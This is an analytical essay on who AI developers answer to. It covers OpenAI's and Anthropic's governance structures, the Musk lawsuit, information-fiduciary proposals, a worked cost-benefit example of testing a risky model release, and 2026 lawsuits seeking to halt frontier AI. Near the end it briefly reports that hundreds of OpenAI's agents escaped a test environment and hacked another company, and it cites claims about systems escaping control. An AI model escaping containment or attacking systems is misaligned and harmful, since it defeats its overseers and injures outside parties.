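OpenAI has come closer than any other frontier developer to having the public as its principal. Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, who can go to court for people who could not sue on their own. But the two states have only about half a percent of the world's people, all of whom OpenAI promises to benefit. The attorneys general also can't order OpenAI to spend another month on tests, as a principal could. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, whom Weiss cites, find that attorneys general often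 enforce charity law weakly because they have limited resources and act infrequently.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose himself. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves at the charity's expense. According to the Daily Journal, his lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury it was as if a museum's gift shop had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

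The case ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on Musk's accusation. A nine-person jury in Oakland deliberated for about two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026). The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. The jury found that Musk had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026).

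The jury answered only questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). Musk called the verdict a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that Musk would have difficulty, because the date he learned of the plans is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke its promises, but it shows how hard such promises are for private people to enforce. A company can change its purpose in small steps over many years, and a donor who waits to see how far it will go may run out of time to sue. Musk could at least argue that his donations had created a trust. Someone whose only connection to OpenAI was being one of the people it promised to benefit would have had a much weaker claim.

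### Google, Meta and SpaceX

No charity controls the other large American developers, and their certificates of incorporation don't state a public benefit. Alphabet and Meta are incorporated in Delaware. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. It later merged with xAI, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, so it now builds frontier models too.

| Developer | Directors' duty | Beneficiary | Who can enforce it |
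|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Care and loyalty | Alphabet and its shareholders | Alphabet's shareholders, usually by suing on the company's behalf |
| Meta | Care and loyalty | Meta and its shareholders | Meta's shareholders, in the same way |
| SpaceX's AI division | Care and loyalty, under Texas law | SpaceX and its shareholders | SpaceX's shareholders, though Texas lets many companies require up to 3% of the shares for a suit on the company's behalf |

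Founders control most of the votes at all three companies, so other shareholders can't replace the board and have to rely on lawsuits. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg could spend heavily on safety without fear of losing his job, as long as he described the spending as good for the company. He could also spend very little, and the law on directors' duties would rarely stop him.

### Adding a duty to the public

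Legislatures could give people outside a company stronger rights. Jack Balkin's influential *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) proposed that online companies should owe fiduciary duties to their users. Patients and clients have to tell doctors and lawyers sensitive things and can't easily check what happens to the information, so the law requires care, confidentiality and loyalty from these professionals. Balkin, a legal scholar, thought companies such as Facebook and Google were in a similar position. Their duties would be lighter than a doctor's. They could still make money from users' data, but not by betraying the trust they had encouraged.

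The idea of an information fiduciary fits chatbots even better than social networks, because many people ask chatbots for the kind of advice they would otherwise get from a professional. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which mortgage to choose, and one lender pays the developer $200 for each new customer. As an information fiduciary, the developer could show a labelled advertisement for that lender, but could not have the model recommend the lender's more expensive mortgage as the best choice to earn the $200.

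Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). The directors of a Delaware company already owe loyalty to its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that if Facebook earns more by keeping people online longer than is good for them, its directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. The duty to users would mean little if shareholders came first, while putting users first would require Facebook to give up much of its business model, which they thought was more than Balkin intended. They also feared that a weak duty would distract legislators from stronger measures, such as limiting the power of dominant companies.

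Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors may pursue profit only within the law. If a statute required a company to be loyal to its users, obeying it would not wrong the shareholders, just as paying the minimum wage does not.

Balkin is right that the two duties can coexist in law. The company would owe a fiduciary duty to its users, while its directors would still owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Investment firms already work this way, because they manage clients' money as fiduciaries and have shareholders of their own. Legislators can also specify which duty prevails. A New York privacy bill of 2019, which did not pass, would have made the duty to consumers override any duty to shareholders.

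Khan and Pozen's argument about incentives is stronger. Directors whose pay and jobs depend on profit will read a vague duty of loyalty as narrowly as the courts allow. A user who received bad mortgage advice may never find out that the developer earned a fee from it, so somebody would have to inspect how the company trains its models and who pays it.

Placing the duty on the company also has a practical advantage. American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to questions about directors' duties, so California can't decide whom the directors of a Delaware company must serve. If Delaware itself imposed a duty to the public, its companies could reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did. But California can regulate how a company treats people in California, wherever the company is incorporated.

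Information fiduciaries would still owe no special duty to people who don't use their products. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Balkin argues that companies that use algorithms owe fiduciary duties only to their clients and users. Their main duty to everyone else is not to make them bear the harm the business causes, which he compares to pollution. So even Balkin, who would extend fiduciary duties further than many lawyers would, puts the general public in the same position as a factory's neighbours.

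He has good reason to stop there, because a duty of loyalty to everybody would be as hard to apply as OpenAI's promise to humanity. A legislature can protect non-users more reliably by requiring particular tests, disclosures or compensation. Directors' ordinary duties would then help, because Delaware law does not let directors knowingly break the law, even to make money for shareholders.

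## What happened when AI companies wrote public benefit into their structure

No legislature has made AI companies owe the public a duty of loyalty, but OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to build a substitute into its structure. Each gave power over the company to mission guardians, people with no financial stake in it, to keep it to its public purpose. If the public can't choose, watch or dismiss a company's managers, perhaps the guardians can do so on the public's behalf.

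### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started as a nonprofit funded by donations, which were far too small to pay for the computing power it wanted. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their investment, up to 100 times. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

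*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that OpenAI warned investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The agreement for one subsidiary put the charitable purpose ahead of profit. Investors also had no claim on licences for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

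Suppose an early investor put in $10 million, with returns capped at 100 times that amount, and the investor's share of the profits eventually came to $1.5 billion. The investor would keep $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million to spend for humanity's benefit. For very large profits, the cap put the nonprofit in the position of the factory's owner, who keeps whatever remains. It would have given the public a share in the gains, which a neighbour can't normally claim.

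But the cap was so high that it might never have applied. Microsoft invested $13 billion, and a hundred times that is $1.3 trillion, more than OpenAI's valuation target for the entire company in late 2026. Below the cap, investors kept their full share of each extra dollar of profit, so they had the usual reasons to want a product released early. The cap also limited only gains, so if a model harmed outsiders, investors would bear no more of the damage than the shareholders of an ordinary company.

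OpenAI dropped the cap on investors' returns when it reorganised in October 2025 and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, which had been entitled to everything above the cap, received a stake of about 26% instead, so it now gains from moderate profits too.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The other restriction, control by the nonprofit's board, was tested in November 2023. On the 17th, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. In agency theory's terms, the directors accused their agent of hiding information from them and used a principal's strongest power, dismissal.

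Investors had no vote on the decision to dismiss Altman, but they didn't need one to get it reversed. Microsoft promised jobs to everyone who worked at OpenAI, and about 700 of its 770 employees threatened to accept, according to Fried and Reiter in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Outside investors who had planned to buy shares from employees began to pull out and considered valuing the company at zero. Altman returned after four days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and their replacements came mostly from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

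The employees had a lot of money at stake. When the share sale finally closed in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the earlier valuation could sell them for about $2.8 million. If the company had collapsed in November, the shares might have been worth nothing.

The board's reasons for acting are still disputed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Fried and Reiter think safety was apparently part of the reason. But an independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). If the review is right, the board tried only to replace a manager it didn't trust, not to stop anything dangerous, and it failed to exercise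 this more basic power.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and planned for guardians from early on. A first version of the trust appeared in the company's investment documents in 2021. When Anthropic published the design in 2023, it justified the trust with an argument very close to the outside-party view. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public has no contract with it and can't charge it for the harm they suffer. Anthropic expected AI to create unprecedentedly large externalities and didn't expect the usual rules of corporate governance to protect the public from them.

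Anthropic's solution was to create "a different kind of stockholder", the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds Class T stock, which has no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number it could elect was to grow to a majority of the board, and since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to renewable one-year terms. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains from the original group. In October 2026 the other trustees were the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One seat was empty. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in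 September 2026.

A right to elect most of the directors is useful only if the trustees exercise it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out who held each seat shortly before the stock market listing. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trustees had not yet replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the company's charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. For several months, the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to.

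The trustees don't run the company. Anthropic has to notify them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but the 2023 design didn't let them block those steps. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust has the power to block important decisions and that its terms were undisclosed. Under the design Anthropic published, trustees who object to a decision have to work through the directors they elected.

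Those directors may not make the decision either. Kevin Frazier, who proposed the citizens' council for model constitutions, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires the board to decide whether to release a powerful and potentially dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes that decision, although the foundation's safety committee can step in. A trustee at Anthropic therefore relies on directors, who rely on executives, who rely on the staff who tested the model, and information can be lost or withheld at each step.

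### What changed with the stock market listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought in a new set of share classes, which Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) calls part of a "novel" structure.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
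| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Until then, the founders keep control of the general vote no matter how many of their other shares they give away, and each has pledged to give away 80%.

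Outside investors lost influence, while the trust kept all its powers on paper. The investors used to elect one director of their own, to a seat Anthropic had created to guarantee that the board would hear their views, but that seat is now part of the general vote.

But employees have a say over one of the trust's four seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, the board's nominating committee can object when the trust fills a "designated" seat or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct. Employees then vote on the matter, presumably with their Class E shares. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

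The trust can fill three seats as it likes, the founders can fill three, and the trust can't fill the seventh if both the committee and the employees object. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

### Whether investors can still end the trust

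Anthropic called its 2023 design an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic didn't publish the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded that nobody outside the company could tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

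Fried and Reiter call this provision a "kill switch". loops didn't find it in the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026. Under that charter, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. loops inferred that the kill switch must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

It is unclear whether the switch survived the listing. The S-1's opening summary of the structure doesn't mention such a power, though its wording that the trust "generally" has authority over the Class T directors leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic did plan for the possibility that the trust's stock would one day cease to exist. KSL quotes the filing's explanation that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

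Even if a supermajority of the general vote can still end the trust, outside investors can no longer reach one by themselves, because the founders hold 50.1% of the vote. The founders could reach it with help from other shareholders. If the threshold were 75%, for example, they would need about half of the Class A votes, and they already own some of those shares. The power to end the trust, which once protected investors from the trustees, would then mainly protect the founders.

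### Money and amoral drift

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but it lost the dispute that followed. One explanation begins with "amoral drift", a term that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used in 2017 for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments.

Suppose a company has a billion shares worth $80 each, and a buyer offers $90 because it plans to cut the company's safety work. Shareholders would gain $10 billion, and the public would suffer $30 billion of harm. Someone with 1,000 shares gains $10,000 by selling and knows that refusing won't stop the takeover. So even people who would oppose the plan if the decision were theirs alone may sell. Directors who see this coming may cut the safety work themselves, so that no buyer can profit by doing it.

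OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against this danger by limiting their shareholders' power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* contends that they guarded against the wrong people. AI startups need scarce engineers and a lot of computing power, and they pay for these partly in shares because they don't have enough cash. Employees and cloud providers become "superstakeholders", who have a shareholder's interest in profit and can also stop the company from operating. At OpenAI, for example, the employees could leave and Microsoft could hire them.

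This explanation fits the events well, but that doesn't show what the employees were thinking. Many may have signed the threat to leave because they admired Altman, distrusted a board that had explained itself badly or didn't want to be the only one on their team who refused. The threat also carried little risk, since Microsoft's offer meant that anyone who left would still have had a job.

If the explanation is right, Anthropic's new structure has a weak point. The company is very hard to take over, so Hart and Zingales's original mechanism hardly applies. But Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the stock and also supply computing power. And OpenAI's employees defeated its board, while Anthropic has given its own employees a vote on the seat that can decide whether the trust has a majority.

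### Computing power and knowledge

Weiss puts more weight on what each side controls than on what it stands to gain, and argues that control of money, computing power and knowledge matters more than formal votes. In 2023 OpenAI's board had the votes, but the company relied on Microsoft's servers. Altman had said a few months earlier that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to them. The employees knew how to build the models, and the directors couldn't have replaced them.

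The two explanations overlap, because superstakeholders are powerful partly through what they supply. But the explanations imply different remedies. Paying engineers entirely in cash would remove their stake in a higher share price, but they could still quit, and a cloud provider that owned no shares could still turn off the servers. On Weiss's view, guardians need their own sources of money, computing power and information to use their votes.

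Knowledge may be the hardest of these to get. OpenAI's board complained that its chief executive had not been candid, and Anthropic's part-time trustees, who don't work at the company, depend even more on what it tells them. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders find it really hard to judge how well such companies are governed, because the law doesn't require the companies to disclose much.

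Anthropic is less exposed to pressure over money and computing than OpenAI was. It buys from several suppliers. Zinner and Beacon Bot report that it has made commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. It kept about $117 billion from the share sales, and Mowshowitz counts another $131 billion that it already had. It could therefore make that year's payments several times over even if a trust-appointed majority delayed a profitable model. But it can meet the later commitments only if its revenue keeps growing, which gives the whole board a reason to avoid long delays.

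Suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner and Beacon Bot point out that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

### Guardians who do too much

Most critics of mission guardians worry that they will be too passive. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they also warn that guardians may start a fight that damages both the company and the cause they are supposed to protect, because guardians don't answer to investors and gain nothing personally from good decisions.

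The precedent for these structures is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could overrule it to protect the brand's "social mission". The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, consumers organised boycotts in response, and lawsuits followed. The directors' attempt to stop the sales helped make them permanent, because in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Unilever separated from its ice cream business in 2025.

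Fried and Reiter believe OpenAI's board made the same kind of mistake. It nearly wiped out the investors and lost its own seats. It may also have left OpenAI less safe, because several of the people Fried and Reiter describe as most concerned about safety later left to start competing companies.

Fried and Reiter don't think OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation did much to prevent a repeat, since the foundation still controls the business. They prefer Anthropic's kill switch, which, as they describe it, lets investors remove the trustees. They expect trustees who know this to be more careful.

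The Ben & Jerry's case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Unilever lost billions in market value and its chief executive resigned, but investors were also angry about its failed £50 billion bid for a division of GlaxoSmithKline in early 2022. The arrangement had also worked quietly for two decades before it broke down, and an ice cream company's guardians can lose an argument without anyone being put in danger.

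Trustees who fear removal through the kill switch will be less likely to provoke a pointless crisis, but also less likely to insist on a safety measure that is expensive and necessary. The Second effect is a drawback that matters more to the public than to investors. In agency theory, whoever can dismiss someone has a good claim to be that person's principal. A kill switch held by investors therefore makes the trustees partly the investors' agents, which the trust was meant to avoid.

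### How much a few cases can show

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that have given guardians power to override investors in this way: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three explanations fit what happened at OpenAI, but they lead to different expectations about the next dispute.

| Explanation | What should happen in another dispute | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
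| Superstakeholders | Staff and partners who own shares side against guardians who would cost them money | Staff with valuable shares support a costly delay |
| Control of money, computing and knowledge | Whoever the company can't replace gets their way, with or without shares | A board prevails over a supplier or a workforce that it badly needs |
| Guardians who do too much | Guardians whom investors can't remove provoke a revolt and end up weaker | Such guardians block a decision, and both they and the company survive |

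Research on a larger group of companies is somewhat more encouraging. Charitable foundations control many businesses in northern Europe, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk in Denmark. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites findings that such companies have been fairly profitable and appear to be valuable to society. They seem to keep to their purpose better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers, and to do well when those directors think of themselves as owners. The chapter expresses doubt that trustees with one-year terms will come to think of themselves as owners. OpenAI's problem is a lack of separation, since most of its foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. The European companies are an imperfect guide, though, because a brewery's foundation doesn't usually have to decide whether to hold back a product worth billions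 of dollars because it might be dangerous.

There is no public record of Anthropic's trust overruling the company's management. The trustees may be weak, they may agree with the managers, or managers may avoid proposals that they expect the trust's directors to reject. Shareholders at other companies rarely vote out a board, but they have done so often enough that the threat influences directors, whereas Anthropic's trustees have never had to show what they would do. Publishing the trust agreement would at least let outsiders see what the trustees could do.

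### Whose agents the guardians are

By Arrow's broad definition, the guardians are the public's agents because their choices affect the public. Altman and Amodei are the public's agents for the same reason, so the definition doesn't explain what the guardians were supposed to add.

They add much less under the stricter definitions. The public didn't choose the trustees and can't remove them or tell them what to do. Frazier calls the selection of five people for such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Ben Bernanke needed a president's nomination and the Senate's confirmation to become chairman of the Federal Reserve, whereas he needed the votes of the other trustees to become a trustee at Anthropic.

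Anthropic set up a "purpose trust", which exists to serve a stated aim and needs no beneficiaries. Members of the public are not its beneficiaries, so it lacks the people who normally enforce a trust, such as the widow or child who benefits from a family trust. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they have little reason to sue over a profitable risk that the trustees allowed.

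Anthropic could reply that independence is valuable. Judges serve the public without taking instructions from it, and a government that could dismiss the trustees might use them to control a very powerful technology. This is a reasonable defence of long terms and protection from dismissal, but it doesn't explain why the public should have no part in choosing the trustees, since elected officials usually appoint judges or the people who select judges.

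Anthropic's trustees are best described as private people who have agreed to look after a public purpose. Anyone who trusts them to do this well has reason to prefer Anthropic's structure to Meta's, which has no such people. But if they do it badly, the public can only complain as an outsider. OpenAI's guardians are slightly closer to public agents, because two elected attorneys general can take them to court under charity law, which gives officials no such power over Anthropic's trustees.

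## What each view would do about one risky release

Someone at a company has to decide when a new model is ready for release, whether or not the company has mission guardians. The five views imply different approaches to that decision, and an invented case makes them easier to compare.

Suppose a developer has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If the developer releases it now, there is a 3% chance that criminals will use it for an attack that does $1 trillion of damage to hospitals, none of which are the developer's customers. Extra testing would cost the developer $10 billion and cut the chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $30 billion to $10 billion, so society would gain $20 billion from tests that cost $10 billion.

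If the developer would bear a share s of the harm, testing saves it 20s and costs it 10. Testing is therefore worth the cost to the developer only if it would bear at least half of the harm.

### When the developer has to pay for the damage

Strict liability should in theory raise the developer's share to 100%, but a company can't lose more than it has. If its assets A are below 1,000, testing saves it 0.02A, so it will test only if 0.02A ≥ 10, or A ≥ 500. Anthropic and OpenAI would meet that threshold at their 2026 valuations. A startup worth 50 would not test, because testing would cost 10 and save it only 1.

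The victims also have to prove that the model contributed to the attack. If they can do this only 40% of the time, even the largest developer pays for only 40% of the harm on average. Testing then saves it 8, less than the tests cost, so it will skip them.

A negligence rule can work when the developer has less wealth. Suppose the developer has to pay only if it skipped the tests. Running them then removes a 3% chance of losing all its assets, A. That saves an expected 0.03A, so assets of about 333 are enough to make testing worthwhile. But the court has to know which tests a careful developer would have run, and the hospitals get nothing if the attack happens despite the tests.

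The law could also require developers to buy insurance. An insurer that could check the tests would charge about 30 without them and 10 with them, which would give even the startup a reason to test. This works only if insurers can pay the claims. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the leading developers, cites Anthropic's warning to its investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk of a catastrophic AI accident.

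### What people could demand under each view

| View | Whom the developer wrongs | Who can complain | What they can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | The whole public, as soon as it skips the tests | A public body acting for the principal | The tests and their results |
| Outside party | The hospitals after an attack, and arguably everyone it exposes to the danger | People who can prove harm, or an official acting for them | Compensation, or sometimes a court order against the release |
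| Stakeholder theory | Everyone whose interests the directors ignored | Anyone, though usually only shareholders can sue | Fair consideration |
| Social license | People whose acceptance the company took for granted | Anyone who can organise a protest or boycott | Whatever their pressure can obtain |
| Public utility | Mainly customers who get poor or overpriced service | Customers, through a commission | Service on fair terms, and safety if the law adds it |

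In the agency view, the developer fails the public by skipping the tests, even in the 97% of cases in which nothing happens. The public body can order the tests and, without waiting for an attack, fine any developer that skips them. If inspectors catch half of the developers that do this, any fine above 20 is enough to deter them. The startup worth 50 could pay a fine just above 20, which is a large advantage over liability for damage of 1,000 that it couldn't cover.

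But a state can impose the same fine without regarding the developer as the public's agent. Someone who holds the outside-party view can support the fine as a way to protect the hospitals when a lawsuit would come too late. The agency view adds a reason to be angry with the developer, but it doesn't make the fine more effective.

Under stakeholder theory, the directors should weigh the hospitals' interests. If they weigh harm to the hospitals less than half as heavily as the company's costs, they will release the model without the tests. A public benefit corporation's directors are in much the same position, because the statute protects either decision if they make it properly.

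Under a social license, the result depends on what people find out. Suppose there is a 40% chance that news of the skipped tests leaks, and a leak would cost the developer 30 in lost customers and staff. Skipping the tests then costs it 12 on average, so it will run them. If people would react only to an actual attack, with a boycott costing the developer 200, the tests would save it just 4. Frazier's citizens' council wouldn't help, because it would approve a model's constitution but have no say over release dates.

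A utility commission could let the developer recover the 10 through its prices, which would remove the developer's reason to skip the tests. But customers would be paying to protect hospitals that aren't customers, and they could reasonably tell the commission they would prefer a cheaper model sooner.

### When delay helps rivals

Now suppose the delay also shifts 15 in profit from the developer to its rivals. Testing then costs the developer 25 in total, but strict liability for the entire harm makes testing worth at most 20 to it. The developer will skip the tests even if it has enough money to compensate every victim. Society would still gain from the tests, because the 15 only moves from one company's shareholders to another's.

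Competition affects the other remedies too. Directors who gave the hospitals' losses full weight would still see testing as a cost of 25 for a benefit of 20, so they would test only if they also counted their rivals' gain. Freeman's definition of a stakeholder is broad enough to include rivals, but few boards would want to justify that to their shareholders. Social pressure worth 12 is no longer enough, and a fine would have to rise above 50 if inspectors still caught only half of the offenders. Negligence works better than strict liability here, because under it skipping the tests would cost a developer with assets of 1,000 an average of 30.

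The simplest remedy is to require every developer to run the tests. If they all have to wait, none loses customers to the others, and each developer's cost falls to about 10. Foreign companies may not be bound by the rule, however. If they would take 5 of the 15, the developer's cost is 15, and full liability is enough to make it test.

Developers could get the same result by agreeing among themselves to wait, but this may be illegal. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers an antitrust suit that accuses four developers of coordinating to slow down AI, possibly harming paying subscribers. Such agreements are suspect under antitrust law because competitors can use them to keep prices high, and a court can't easily tell whether companies delayed a product for safety or for profit. A legal requirement to test avoids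 this problem because it doesn't depend on an agreement between the companies.

The claim that society loses nothing when rivals gain also depends on the rivals being about as careful. Suppose the developer's customers move to a company whose model adds 12 to expected harm. Testing still prevents 20 of harm, but the total cost is now 22, so society would be better off if this developer did not test. This is the second-best problem with Joseph Heath's approach, and it gives regulators another reason to apply the rule to every developer.

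### Where the remedies conflict

A fixed rule removes the discretion that stakeholder theory gives directors, so it would require tests even when they aren't worth running. For some models, the same tests would reduce expected harm by only 2 and still cost 10, a net loss of 8. If directors left to themselves never ran the tests, a rule that covered every release would do more good than harm only if more than 44% of releases were as risky as the one in the example. Directors know more than a regulator about which releases are risky, and they would make better decisions than the rule if they used that knowledge for the public's benefit. But they also have a reason to describe a risky release as safe. A sensible compromise would let a company skip the tests if an independent evaluator agreed that they were unnecessary.

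A utility's duty to serve conflicts with the power to withhold a dangerous model. In the example, a customer with a right to the model could complain about the delay, while the hospitals would want a longer one. Safety probably has to take priority for a first release, because customers can usually manage with the old model for three more months. Customers have a much stronger claim when the developer or the government wants to withdraw a model they have already built their work around.

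All five views support disclosure. A principal needs to know what its agent did, and victims need evidence for their lawsuits. Boycotts, boards and commissions also depend on information. Disclosure can also change the developer's decision. If publishing the test records raised the victims' chance of proving their case from 40% to 70%, the tests would save the developer 14 instead of 8, which is enough to cover their cost if rivals don't gain from the delay.

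The views differ on who should get the information. Securities law makes companies disclose risks to investors. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, Anthropic's filing contains more than 90 pages of them, including "existential risks to humanity". A hospital would learn little from those pages about whether a particular model could break into its computers. It needs to know which flaws the model can find, in time to fix them. Publishing the same details would help criminals, so a developer may have to tell hospitals and software companies first and everyone else later.

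### The lawsuit to stop frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on that date (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). They also want to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable AI.

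The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful. Two are developing self-improving AI and developing AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes as harm to public health and enjoyment. People have long used nuisance law against factories whose smoke spreads over a town.

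The complaint's title lists only violations of the Unfair Competition Law. Its opening pages accuse the companies of endangering the public but not of disloyalty to it, and the press accounts don't mention a fiduciary duty either. The omission is striking because the defendants include OpenAI's foundation, whose organisation had announced a fiduciary duty to humanity. The nonprofits chose a theory that applies equally to Meta, which made no such promise. They quote warnings by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence that the companies knew about the danger.

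The suit therefore fits the outside-party view. California lets private plaintiffs sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, so even the nonprofits' right to sue depends on their own losses. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. A principal could complain about a disobedient agent without showing such a loss.

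In the invented case, a freeze would block the release even if the developer ran the tests. If the release is worth 60 to the developer and its customers before counting the tests and the harm, society would still gain 40 from it after testing, and a freeze would prevent that gain. The nonprofits could answer that the example assumes too much. They say in their complaint that there is no reliable way to control these systems, so perhaps no available test would cut the chance of disaster from 3% to 1%. And if the disaster could be human extinction, 1,000 is far too low a figure for the harm. On those assumptions, a freeze could be the right choice under nearly any of the five views.

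Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks the nonprofits will find it much harder to show that the law authorises a court to suspend a whole category of technology. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed, and judges may prefer to leave such a large decision to legislators.

State governments have asked for narrower orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In its complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs also relies on unfair-practices and nuisance law and says it aims to protect the state's citizens. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

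The oversight Florida wants is much closer to the tests in the example than a freeze is. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI said after Florida's request that it had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI had other reasons for caution. In July, hundreds of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. OpenAI also said that AI policies should apply to the entire industry. OpenAI would naturally prefer this, but the example supports its argument, since an order against one developer costs that developer 25 and an order against all of them costs each about 10. The nonprofits' suit has an advantage over Florida's here because it names five competitors.

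### The American release framework

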